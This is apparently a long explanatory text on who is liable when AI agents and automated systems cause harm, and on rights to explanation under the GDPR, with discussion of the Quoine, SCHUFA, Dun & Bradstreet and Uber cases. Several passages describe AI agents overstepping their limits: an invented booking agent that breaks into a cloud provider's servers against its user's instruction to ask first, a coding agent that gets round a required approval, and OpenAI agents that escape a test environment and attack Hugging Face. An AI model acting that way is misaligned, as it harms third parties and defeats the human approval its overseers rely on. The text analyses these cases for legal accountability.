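Parties who expect an AI agent to make mistakes can agree in advance who will bear the losses. IMDA gives the example of a company whose agent buys goods and whose employees review the purchases once a week. The company can negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within the week. But the stronger party usually writes the terms. According to Dickinson Wright, the updated commercial terms of one of the biggest builders of AI agents make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Subject to laws that restrict unfair disclaimers, such a term can settle whether the provider or its customer pays, but it cannot take away the rights of those who never signed it, such as a suspended driver or a hacked company.

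### Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade

A party can sometimes escape a contract made by mistake if the other side knew of the mistake and took advantage of it. If programs made the contract, a court has to decide whose knowledge to examine.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. In April 2017 it changed some passwords without updating the program that placed most of the exchange's orders. Most orders stopped, and the exchange's software treated two customers as unable to cover their loans. It automatically bought ether, a cryptocurrency, on their behalf at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software was offering ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

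B2C2 won its contract claim in the Singapore Court of Appeal in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). The majority relied on both programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. Neither company knew about the trades when they happened, so the judges looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the program. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept such an offer, and whether he was trying to exploit this. B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had inserted the price of 10 bitcoin for moments when the exchange showed too few orders to calculate a price from. This kept the software running and protected B2C2 if an unexpected trade went through. Boonen had not foreseen the chain of failures at Quoine, and the court found that he did not know of the mistake.

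The commentators Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had called it unrealistic to ask whether a programmer knew of a future mistake. The court answered that the programmer need only have contemplated the type of mistake, not its details. It also extended the relevant period up to the moment of the contract, so Boonen's knowledge would have counted if he had discovered the mistake later and left the program running to profit from the mistake.

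This test fits a deterministic program because a person chose the decisive number. Boonen chose 10 bitcoin, so a court could ask him why, just as a forum could ask why the suspension threshold is 60. Nobody puts the terms of a particular deal into an agent built on a language model. The developer trained the model on text, the deployer wrote general instructions and the user set a task. None of them is the programmer as Boonen was, and perhaps none ever contemplated the offer that the agent made. If a court applied the test literally, it would find no guilty knowledge in most cases, and the less a company understood its agent, the safer it would be from liability. IMDA warns that companies in control of an agent might disclaim liability because it behaved unexpectedly.

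The extended period is more useful for agents. A company that learns its agent is exploiting other people's errors, and leaves it running, itself knows about the errors. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could have thought the price was anything but a gross error. This test works equally well for an agent, because it depends on the deal and not on what the programmer was thinking. The objection is that nobody could be sure an automated bargain was final until a court had judged it reasonable. That seems a small worry when the price is 250 times the market rate, though it would be a serious one if traders could reopen every bad bargain.

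The majority ruled only on deterministic programs and one doctrine of contract law. Whether Singapore's courts would reason the same way about agents remains open.

### Proving carelessness along a chain of companies

People who have no contract with the company usually have to rely on negligence. They must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and so caused them a foreseeable kind of loss. IMDA tests these requirements on an invented case.

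Company Y offers a personal assistant that operates a computer for its user. Y warns in its terms that the agent may take unexpected actions and that users remain responsible for what it does. A user, Alice, gives the agent access to a document, stored with a cloud company, Z, that contains her personal and card details. In every task, she instructs the agent to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact step. She tells it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent cannot open the document. It breaks into Z's servers to get her details, which prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' data. Some of those customers lose money to identity theft.

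The agent wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning text a language model produces before it acts, that the break-in was a high-impact action that would normally require Alice's permission. It added that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

Z and the victims of identity theft have no contract with Y or with the developer of the language model, so they would have to prove negligence. IMDA goes through the possible defendants one by one:

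| Possible defendant | What the claimant would have to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Too little training or testing against illegal actions and ignored instructions, or silence about known weaknesses | It had no dealings with the claimants and did not know how others would use the model |
| Tool provider, whose software carried out the agent's clicks | It should have blocked the actions that led to the break-in | The tool worked as intended |
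| Company Y | Inadequate testing of the complete agent, weak arrangements for human approval, or undisclosed risks | Y gave a warning, and may be too distant from the claimants to owe them a duty |
| Alice | A reasonable non-technical user would have given better instructions or watched the agent | She told it to ask first, and constant watching is a heavy burden |
| Z, if the victims sue it | Its security fell below a reasonable standard | In the example, Z followed industry standards |

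The duty of care is the first obstacle. Everyone in the chain could foresee that carelessness might hurt somebody, but Singapore's courts also require a sufficiently close relationship between the parties. If Y owed Z a duty simply because its agent could reach Z's servers, it would owe one to almost everyone on the internet. A possible answer is that companies release such agents for use at scale and people already expect those companies to keep their products secure, though courts would still have to decide where the duty ends.

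Causation is harder to prove. The chain of thought is good evidence for Alice if a court believes it. It suggests that the agent recognised her instruction and overrode it, so stricter wording would probably not have helped. That would suggest the cause was the model's training, or Y's failure to install a technical barrier that worked whether or not the model followed instructions. But the chain of thought may not faithfully explain the action, and IMDA cautions against assuming that it does. Without that evidence, the claimants would need experts to separate the effects of training, system design and instructions, probably using records that the defendants hold.

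Foreseeability also depends on how a court describes the harm. The defendant usually needs to have foreseen only the type of harm, not how it came about. The company behind a trading agent can foresee that customers will lose money, even if nobody expected the agent to steal it from other accounts. A court would probably find the harm to Z foreseeable if it described it as "financial loss from an agent's unauthorised action", but probably not if it described it as "a cyberattack by a class-booking assistant". Some members of the IMDA group argued that developers already know agents are unpredictable and so accept the risk. That argument is too general on its own, because the defendant must have foreseen a type of harm, not just that something unexpected might happen.

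What is foreseeable also changes with experience. The group discussed a real incident in which a coding agent needed approval from a head of engineering who was off work, and found a way round the requirement. The discussion paper appeared in May 2026, and in July OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into another company's systems. A developer whose agent did something similar in 2027 would therefore find it harder to argue that the behaviour was unforeseeable.

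California's law AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, they can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that somebody else was partly at fault, and the statute does not create strict liability. If Alice's case came before a Californian court, Y could not defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own. It could still argue that no reasonable company would have expected a break-in, and much of its evidence would be the same.

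Many lawyers think existing law can deal with harm caused by AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which brings together judges, lawyers and industry experts, published a legal statement on such harm in July 2026. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the taskforce concluded that English law can largely deal with it without a special regime. The statement does not bind the courts. Most of the IMDA group took a similar view, but they also expected claimants to struggle with the cost and complexity of proof. For a driver who has lost €600, the cost alone may rule out a claim, because experts who can examine a learning system will probably charge more than she could win.

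The IMDA group also accepted that everyone in Alice's chain might have taken reasonable care. Z and the victims would then recover nothing in negligence and would bear the loss themselves. This is the legal counterpart of a responsibility gap, but a legislature can close it by making someone pay even when no one was careless.

### Payment without proof of carelessness

Under existing product liability law, if a toaster with faulty wiring burns down a kitchen, the owner does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly extends this rule to software, including AI. As IMDA notes, it covers defects in AI systems that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

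The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the Directive makes each easier to prove. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

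Autonomy is less of an excuse under this regime. The Directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is as safe as people are entitled to expect. Matthias, by contrast, argued that a learning lift's errors are unavoidable and are not product defects. Unpredictability can still be a defence, because a manufacturer generally escapes liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence.

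The Directive would not compensate the suspended driver, because it covers only death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses professionally. It covers lost earnings only if they follow from an injury. It would not cover the losses in Alice's case either. Z could not claim because it is a company, and only natural persons can. The other customers had their data leaked and lost money to identity theft, but neither harm is enough by itself.

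In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped with claims of this kind when they were based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's proven fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claimants with purely financial losses depend on each member state's ordinary liability rules, which may or may not make proof easier.

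American courts have begun to apply product liability to AI without new legislation. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a wrongful-death case about a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed without deciding whether they were justified. The AI LEAD Act, a bill announced by Senator Josh Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), would classify AI systems as products nationwide.

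Legislators could go beyond liability for defective products and make the companies behind an agent strictly liable for any harm it does. The IMDA group considered letting victims claim from any of several defined companies, or from one company that pays first and recovers contributions from the others. Victims would no longer have to trace the fault. The main objection is that strict liability treats careful and careless companies alike. *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a Business Times article by a government technologist, argues more strongly that the incentive to test disappears if the payout is the same either way.

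A company that must compensate everyone its system wrongs has a reason to test the system, because testing reduces the number of payouts. Suppose a test would cost a ride-hailing company €20,000 a year and prevent 60 wrongful suspensions, each of which costs a driver €600. If the company must compensate every driver, the test saves €36,000 in payouts, more than the test costs. Under a negligence rule, the company has little financial reason to do more than the court's standard of reasonable care requires, and little reason to do even that if drivers cannot afford to sue.

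The objection is stronger against some versions of strict liability. IMDA suggests that a legislature might cap compensation to avoid open-ended risk. If the cap were €200 per driver, the test would save only €12,000 and the company would not buy it. The incentive is also weak if an insurer charges the same premium whether or not the company tests, if the company would go bankrupt before paying, or if the party that pays cannot improve the system. Users who never bear the loss may also supervise their agents less carefully.

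### Crime without a guilty mind

Criminal law has more difficulty with autonomy, because most serious offences require a guilty state of mind. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and also gives victims a civil claim if they lose at least $5,000. An employee who broke into Z's servers would be an obvious defendant. If an agent broke in while its user was asleep, it would be harder to identify a person who intended the access, because the company that built the agent may not have known until afterwards either.

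On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which is meant to close this gap. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would apply the existing hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. State and federal attorneys general could also sue to stop them. Despite the headline, the bill would hold only people and companies liable, for choices they made before the break-in.

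An agent cannot be reckless in the legal sense, so a court would have to look for recklessness in the operator. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley himself said users would be liable under the bill if they deployed agents recklessly. He also invoked the principle "if you break it, you pay for it", but that describes strict liability, which the bill does not impose.

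The standard for developers is low for a criminal offence. Someone who merely "had reason to know" of a danger may only have been careless, yet Murphy spoke of prison for the heads of AI companies. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that speakers at a congressional event that October warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because an agent did something unlawful. In early November the proposal was still a bill, and it may well not become law, because President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.

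### Attaching a machine's conduct to an owner

Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's CodeX centre, think the puzzle about intent rests on a misunderstanding. In a white paper that Mondaq summarises, they call an AI system a "phantom agent" because it acts in ways that affect people's rights, but the law does not recognise it as something that can be held responsible. They see no need to make it a legal person. Courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. Courts could likewise treat an AI system's actions as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute that intent to the people or companies behind the system.

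Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to do so: how far the system departed from what a human directed, how persistently it pursued a goal despite obstacles, whether its design invited people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and where the deployer used it. Alice's agent would score highly on most of them. Nobody directed the break-in, the agent carried on when the document was unavailable, and Y marketed it as a personal assistant. Opacity would also count towards liability, so being unable to explain its agent would not protect a company.

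This is a sensible way to decide who should compensate Z, but it is less convincing for crimes. When a court attributes intent to a corporation, it usually starts with what some human in the corporation knew or wanted. With an agent, there may be no such human. Under the first factor, the case for treating the system's conduct as intentional also gets stronger the further the system strayed from its instructions. A developer could then be punished for an intention far from what any human intended.

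Matthias Artzt, a lawyer, and John deVadoss, an AI researcher, avoid this difficulty in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* by arguing that legal duties should follow from the earlier decision to let an agent act without prior human review. Somebody made that decision, and a court can ask what they knew when they made it.

A group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center starts from medieval English animal law. As Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes it, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can be held accountable for them:

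- A low-risk system with an owner is like a Pomeranian. A city's advice chatbot is an example, and the city must correct its mistakes and compensate anyone harmed.
- A high-risk system with an owner is like a pit bull. It needs closer regulation, and a hospital whose software prioritises emergency patients can be liable for the result.
- A low-risk system without an owner is like a fox. Society mostly tolerates an open model that thousands of developers have copied and modified, although someone who shares a malicious one can be liable.
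- A high-risk system without an owner is like a wolf, and regulation should keep it away from anything dangerous.

The group wants high-risk agents to carry digital "dog tags" that identify their owner, permissions and capabilities. Where no human is traceable, Weinstock suggests treating the agent rather like a corporation, with compensation from public funds or industry-funded insurance pools. Tags would help a victim find a defendant, but they would do little for Alice's victims, who can already identify Y and still have to prove that it owed them a duty and breached it. Even when the owner is known, the question of liability may never reach a court. MyCity, New York City's chatbot for small businesses, told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips, but the city never had to defend the advice in court.

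### Who answered for the incidents of 2026

The magazine's example of wolves is the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026. By the group's criteria, these agents were closer to pit bulls. They were dangerous, and their makers had not expected the attack, but they had an owner that admitted responsibility within days.

OpenAI reported on 21 July that its agents had carried out the attack after escaping from a test environment that the company had believed was isolated. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated with each other and about 700 had taken part in the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Besides Hugging Face, the agents targeted an Australian government website containing health information, and OpenAI has notified dozens of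 third parties about unwanted activity, as Dickinson Wright reports.

OpenAI gave an account to organisations its agents had affected and to the public. In Bovens's terms, this was mostly informing. A notified organisation can ask questions, but it cannot compel an answer unless a law entitles it to one.

A US Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley came closer to being a forum when it held a hearing on the risk of rogue agents on 30 September. Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that companies often have to use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, because agents do too much, too quickly, for detailed human supervision. He asked for more public disclosure of incidents. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps. A Senate subcommittee can expose and criticise a company's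 conduct, but it cannot fine the company or award damages to victims.

Courts can award damages, and Dickinson Wright had counted two lawsuits against OpenAI by 9 November, neither from Hugging Face or the Australian government. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, sued under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws, arguing that OpenAI cannot avoid the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it". AB 316 supports that argument in a Californian civil case by barring the excuse. But computer-access laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, and AB 316 does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing.

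Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asking the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. Such an order could constrain OpenAI far more than paying one victim would, but it would not compensate the organisations that its agents attacked. OpenAI is contesting the non-profit's suit, pointing out that it published a technical report, slowed its development and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards, all without a court order.

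## What the law requires a decision-maker to explain

In the European Union, data protection law lets a driver suspended by a ride-hailing company's software demand to know how the software reached the decision. She does not have to prove first that anyone is liable. Laws on credit, AI and privacy in Europe and the United States create similar rights.

Most of these laws assume a chain of five steps. The company tells her that software made the decision (notice) and how (explanation). She objects (challenge), a person with the power to change the decision looks at it again (human review), and the company reinstates her if the decision was wrong (correction). Each step depends on the earlier ones. If she reaches a reviewer without an explanation, she can do little more than insist that she is honest. If nobody tells her about her rights, she may never reach a reviewer. Nearly two in five Dutch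 residents did not know that they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions, according to research that the Dutch data protection authority published in April 2026 (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*).

### Three purposes, and whether people have a moral right

An explanation can serve three purposes. It can justify the system by giving reasons for its rules, such as why the suspension threshold is 60. It can offer recourse by telling a person what they can change to get a better decision next time. Or it can support contestation by helping a person challenge a past decision as wrong.

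The same explanation rarely serves all three. Take the driver with all three marks, who scores 90. If the company tells her that she would have kept working had her account been older, she has some recourse, because accounts get older. But that gives her nothing to contest, since her account really is new. If the company tells her which trip produced the detour flag, she can contest the flag by showing that the road was closed. Neither statement justifies counting a flag more than twice as heavily against a new driver.

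The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes a moral case for all three in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She assumes that people have a right when an interest of theirs is important enough to place duties on others, and the burden on those others is reasonable. She calls the interest here informed self-advocacy, the ability to act on one's own interests and values and to represent them to decision-makers. People need it most in institutions that have power over them and that they cannot realistically avoid, such as workplaces, schools and courts. They have to know the rules in advance to plan around them. They also have to know which rules and facts produced a result to object to a mistake, and what is supposed to justify a rule to object to the rule itself. Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to both causal and normative explanations, and that the burden of providing them is tolerable.

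Her argument suits the driver, because the driver depends on the company for her income and cannot negotiate its rules. It is weaker for a shop customer whose card payment fails once and who can pay in cash. It also does not settle who should receive the explanation. A trade union with the full formula might advocate for drivers better than each of them could alone, although it would still need the facts of each case.

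John Zerilli and co-authors object that such demands may hold machines to a higher standard than people. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), they review evidence that people often have poor insight into why they decided as they did. Nobody asks a judge to describe the activity in her brain, and a manager who rejects a job applicant usually needs to give only a sentence or two of explanation. Zerilli and co-authors suspect that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are and then expect machines to match that estimate. They still want machines to explain their decisions, but by giving aims and considerations, as people do with each other, rather than by describing their internal workings.

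This is a good objection to demanding the source code, but not to telling the driver which facts raised her score. There are also reasons to ask somewhat more of the company than of a manager. The company's formula applies to every driver on the platform, so a flaw in it can affect far more people than one manager's prejudice. The company can also run its program again with one fact changed and see what happens, which nobody can do with a manager. This makes a higher standard easier to meet, and so easier to defend. Legislators can also avoid the double standard by requiring reasons whether a person or a machine decides, as American credit law has done for decades.

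### Whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, governs how organisations handle personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

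Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require an organisation to tell people about automated decision-making without being asked, and Article 15 entitles people to ask about it later. All three require the organisation to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences for the person. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble. Recitals guide judges in reading a law but do not bind anyone by themselves.

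Scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in a widely cited article that it would. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They pointed out that legislators had considered putting such a right in the binding text but had left it in the recital. Articles 13 and 14 also require an organisation to provide information before it makes any decision, so that information can only describe the system in general. Article 15 uses the same words, so they argued that it probably requires no more.

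On this reading, the company could tell every driver only that it considers detours, ratings and the age of the account. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it and let her exercise her rights. A general description would not let a driver contest her suspension, because she needs to know that she scored 90 and why. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations bind national courts, later reasoned in much the same way.

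### When a score is itself the decision

The CJEU first had to settle who makes an automated decision. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, collects data about people's loans, cards and missed payments, calculates scores that predict whether they will pay their debts, and passes the scores to banks, shops and landlords. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts that a consumer whose credit application had failed because of a SCHUFA score asked for information about the logic behind it and for data to be erased. SCHUFA had supplied the score, but the bank had refused the credit.

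Verfassungsblog (2023) lists three conditions for Article 22: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, it was clear that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically and that a refusal of credit was significant, so the dispute was about whether a score could be a decision. The CJEU held that it can. According to PayTechLaw's *ECJ on data processing practices of credit agencies*, calculating the score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to make, perform or end a contract.

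The court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If the bank alone had counted as making a decision, the consumer could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The judgment places the duty to explain on the company that has the information. If a ride-hailing company bought its fraud scores from a supplier and suspended every driver who scored 60 or more, the supplier would owe drivers the explanation.

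A drawback of the ruling is that the special duty to explain no longer applies if an employee weighs the score against other evidence and often departs from it, because the decision is then not automated. That is reasonable if the employee can explain the decision herself, but she may know as little about the score as the bank did about SCHUFA's. A company may therefore prefer to add a human rather than explain its software. The law discourages this only if regulators check that the human actually influences decisions. The Dutch authority's draft guidance requires reviewers to have real power to overrule the software and to use it when warranted.

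### What the explanation has to contain

An Austrian known in the court papers as CK was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and cited trade secrecy in refusing to say more. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, was satisfied even though the agency gave no further information, so CK sued again.

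The Viennese court appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

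In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ended the scholarly dispute by holding that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making worked and of the result. The court reasoned that the information exists mainly so that people can express a view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The recital confirmed this conclusion, but the right comes from the binding text of Article 15.

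The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data concisely and intelligibly, even if its system is complicated. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step does not meet this duty, because most people would understand neither. The law firm A&O Shearman's *CJEU Issues Judgment On Balancing The Right Of Access* (2025) points out that earlier guidelines had said only that companies need not disclose the full algorithm. After the CJEU's judgment, disclosing it is not enough to meet the duty.

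The court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. The ride-hailing company could give one by telling the driver that she would have kept working if her account had been older or if there had been no detour flag. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how it used them.

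CK's case also had a more serious problem than vagueness. The information she received, including a score, showed that her credit was very good, while the profile behind the refusal apparently showed that she could not be trusted with €10 a month. The Viennese court saw clear signs that the information was false. According to the CJEU, if the agency had withheld the profile it made for the phone operator, CK was entitled to a copy. If the two results differed, the agency had to explain the difference and describe how it had reached the one behind the refusal.

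The word "actually" therefore makes faithfulness a legal requirement, so an explanation that describes some other calculation does not comply, however clear and convincing it is. But the judgment gives CK little means of checking. The Viennese court had asked whether she must receive enough information to verify the account, and the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. If checking requires other people's data, the agency has to submit the data to the regulator or a court, which decides how much CK may see. CK discovered the mismatch only because her good score contradicted the refusal, a clue that a driver would not have if she received a false but consistent letter blaming her low rating.

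The same procedure applies to trade secrets. A company that considers the information secret must show it to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests in that case. Austrian law had generally denied access where it would endanger a business secret, but the CJEU ruled that member states may not settle the matter in advance. A&O Shearman expects questions about when companies should consult a regulator, and more work for regulators. That work is probably unavoidable if someone other than the company is to judge its claim of secrecy.

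Under this judgment, companies must explain their procedure and principles so that people can contest a result, but they do not have to justify the system. If a company used a threshold of 20 because it counted only €100 of each driver's €600 loss, it might have to reveal the threshold, but the judgment does not plainly oblige it to reveal the €100. European law has mostly secured the causal kind of explanation, one of the two kinds Vredenburgh distinguishes.

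### How Germany's highest civil court applied the rulings

In 2014, before the GDPR, Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed SCHUFA to keep its scoring formula secret. The claimant had needed three attempts to get a car loan because SCHUFA had at first confused her with someone who had a similar name. SCHUFA then found that it had almost no data on her, and scored her by comparison with a group of similar people. Die Zeit's *Bundesgerichtshof* (2014) reports that SCHUFA told her the scores but not how it had calculated them, and the court thought that was enough.

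The same court ruled on SCHUFA again on 21 October 2026, in four cases. Each claimant had received a letter in 2023 with their stored data and a table of the scores SCHUFA had sent its customers in the previous twelve months, including risk ratings for each type of data. The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had weighed those types, and the Higher Regional Court in Dresden largely sided with them. The Federal Court set aside the Dresden judgments and sent the cases back.

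Its reason followed from the SCHUFA judgment. A score is an automated decision only if some business relied heavily on it, and Dresden had not established that any business had. Claimants rarely know how a bank reached its decision, so the court made this easier to prove. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil*, a claimant has to show only that SCHUFA sent a score to a business and that the business made an unfavourable decision at about the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive. *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* notes that SCHUFA can rebut this. It would presumably do so with evidence from the business that made the decision.

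The claimants did better on the substance than the result suggests. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, explains that where a score was decisive, SCHUFA must say how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It cannot refuse merely by calling its method a business secret. If the Dresden court finds that the claimants had a right to an explanation, the letters of 2023 did not provide one. But the top civil court doubted whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. That fits the requirement that a score be decisive, since no bank sees the base score and so none can rely on it.

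Martin Baumann of the privacy organisation noyb said that the ruling gradually erodes the right, because people must first show that they have suffered a significant disadvantage (Berliner Morgenpost's *Schufa*). The wording of Article 15 partly supports him, since it requires information about the logic "at least in those cases" that Article 22 covers, which leaves room for a wider duty. Under the ruling, a tenant who wants to correct an error before applying for a flat has to wait until a landlord turns her down.

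German legislators have removed much of this difficulty for credit scores. From 20 November 2026, credit agencies must disclose on request every score they calculated in the previous twelve months, the data behind it and the criteria that influenced it most (ZDFheute, *Schufa-Score*). This duty applies even without a refusal (Reuters, *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht*, 2026). Since March 2026, SCHUFA has also been introducing a simpler score that awards points on twelve criteria. This may help consumers more than a better explanation of the old score would, because they can see for themselves what earns points.

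### The Uber case

The largest penalty so far for automated decisions concerns a real system much like the invented one. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers in Europe whom it flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to inflate fares or accepting trips without intending to complete them. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, and the Dutch data protection authority found that some of these blocks were permanent.

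In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The complaint led to a €10 million fine in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and a €290 million fine in 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The third decision, dated 17 August 2026, imposed a fine of €824,990,000.

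The Dutch authority fined Uber on two grounds, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber had broken the prohibition in Article 22 because no human took part in decisions that cost drivers their income. It had also broken Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about automated decision-making. Uber had thus failed at the first step of the chain as well as at human review. The authority says Uber has since ended the violations.

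Uber has appealed the decision. According to Sterling in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never permanently removed a driver automatically, and that its policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions. It also calls the fine disproportionate, since in 2021 it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings.

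The appeal may depend partly on whether software removed drivers permanently, a point on which the authority and Uber disagree. If Uber proves that a human decided every permanent removal, the most serious finding fails, though the authority could still rely on the temporary suspensions. Even short suspensions may matter to people who live on their fares.

Uber's argument about human review is weaker if the review came after the suspension. If an exception to the prohibition applies, for example because automation is necessary for the contract, later human review is one of the safeguards that make the decision lawful. Otherwise, it cannot repair the original breach. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have looked at these decisions first. A token review beforehand would not have been enough either. In an earlier case, brought by drivers whom Uber had dismissed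 for alleged fraud, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in 2023 that the human role had been little more than symbolic.

The count of 126 drivers covers only one year of the period and leaves out everyone Uber suspended on suspicion of fraud, so the fine is less disproportionate than the resulting figure of about €6.5 million per driver suggests. Regulators also base such fines on turnover, to deter large companies, rather than on the number of people affected. The maximum is 4% of worldwide turnover, and PPC Land puts this fine at about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 total of roughly €44.5 billion.

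The fine does not go to the drivers either. A Swiss digital rights group, PersonalData.io, is preparing a class action to claim compensation for them. The fine itself may not stand in full, because courts often reduce or annul large penalties years later. According to an analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled or was under challenge.

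In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company would be allowed to decide by software alone even if a human could have made the decision. If that text had applied at the time, Uber could have argued more easily that its contracts with drivers made automation necessary, but it would still have needed to inform the drivers and offer a human review.

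### Other laws that require reasons

Several other laws now require explanations, or soon will. They differ most in what triggers the duty.

| Law | Who is covered | Trigger | What people must be told | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | Anyone in the EU whose personal data an organisation uses for the decision | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | That software decides, the logic actually applied, and the consequences | Data protection authorities and courts |
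| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Consumers seeking most loans up to €100,000, other than mortgages | A credit assessment that involves automated processing | How the lender assessed them, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | National authorities and courts |
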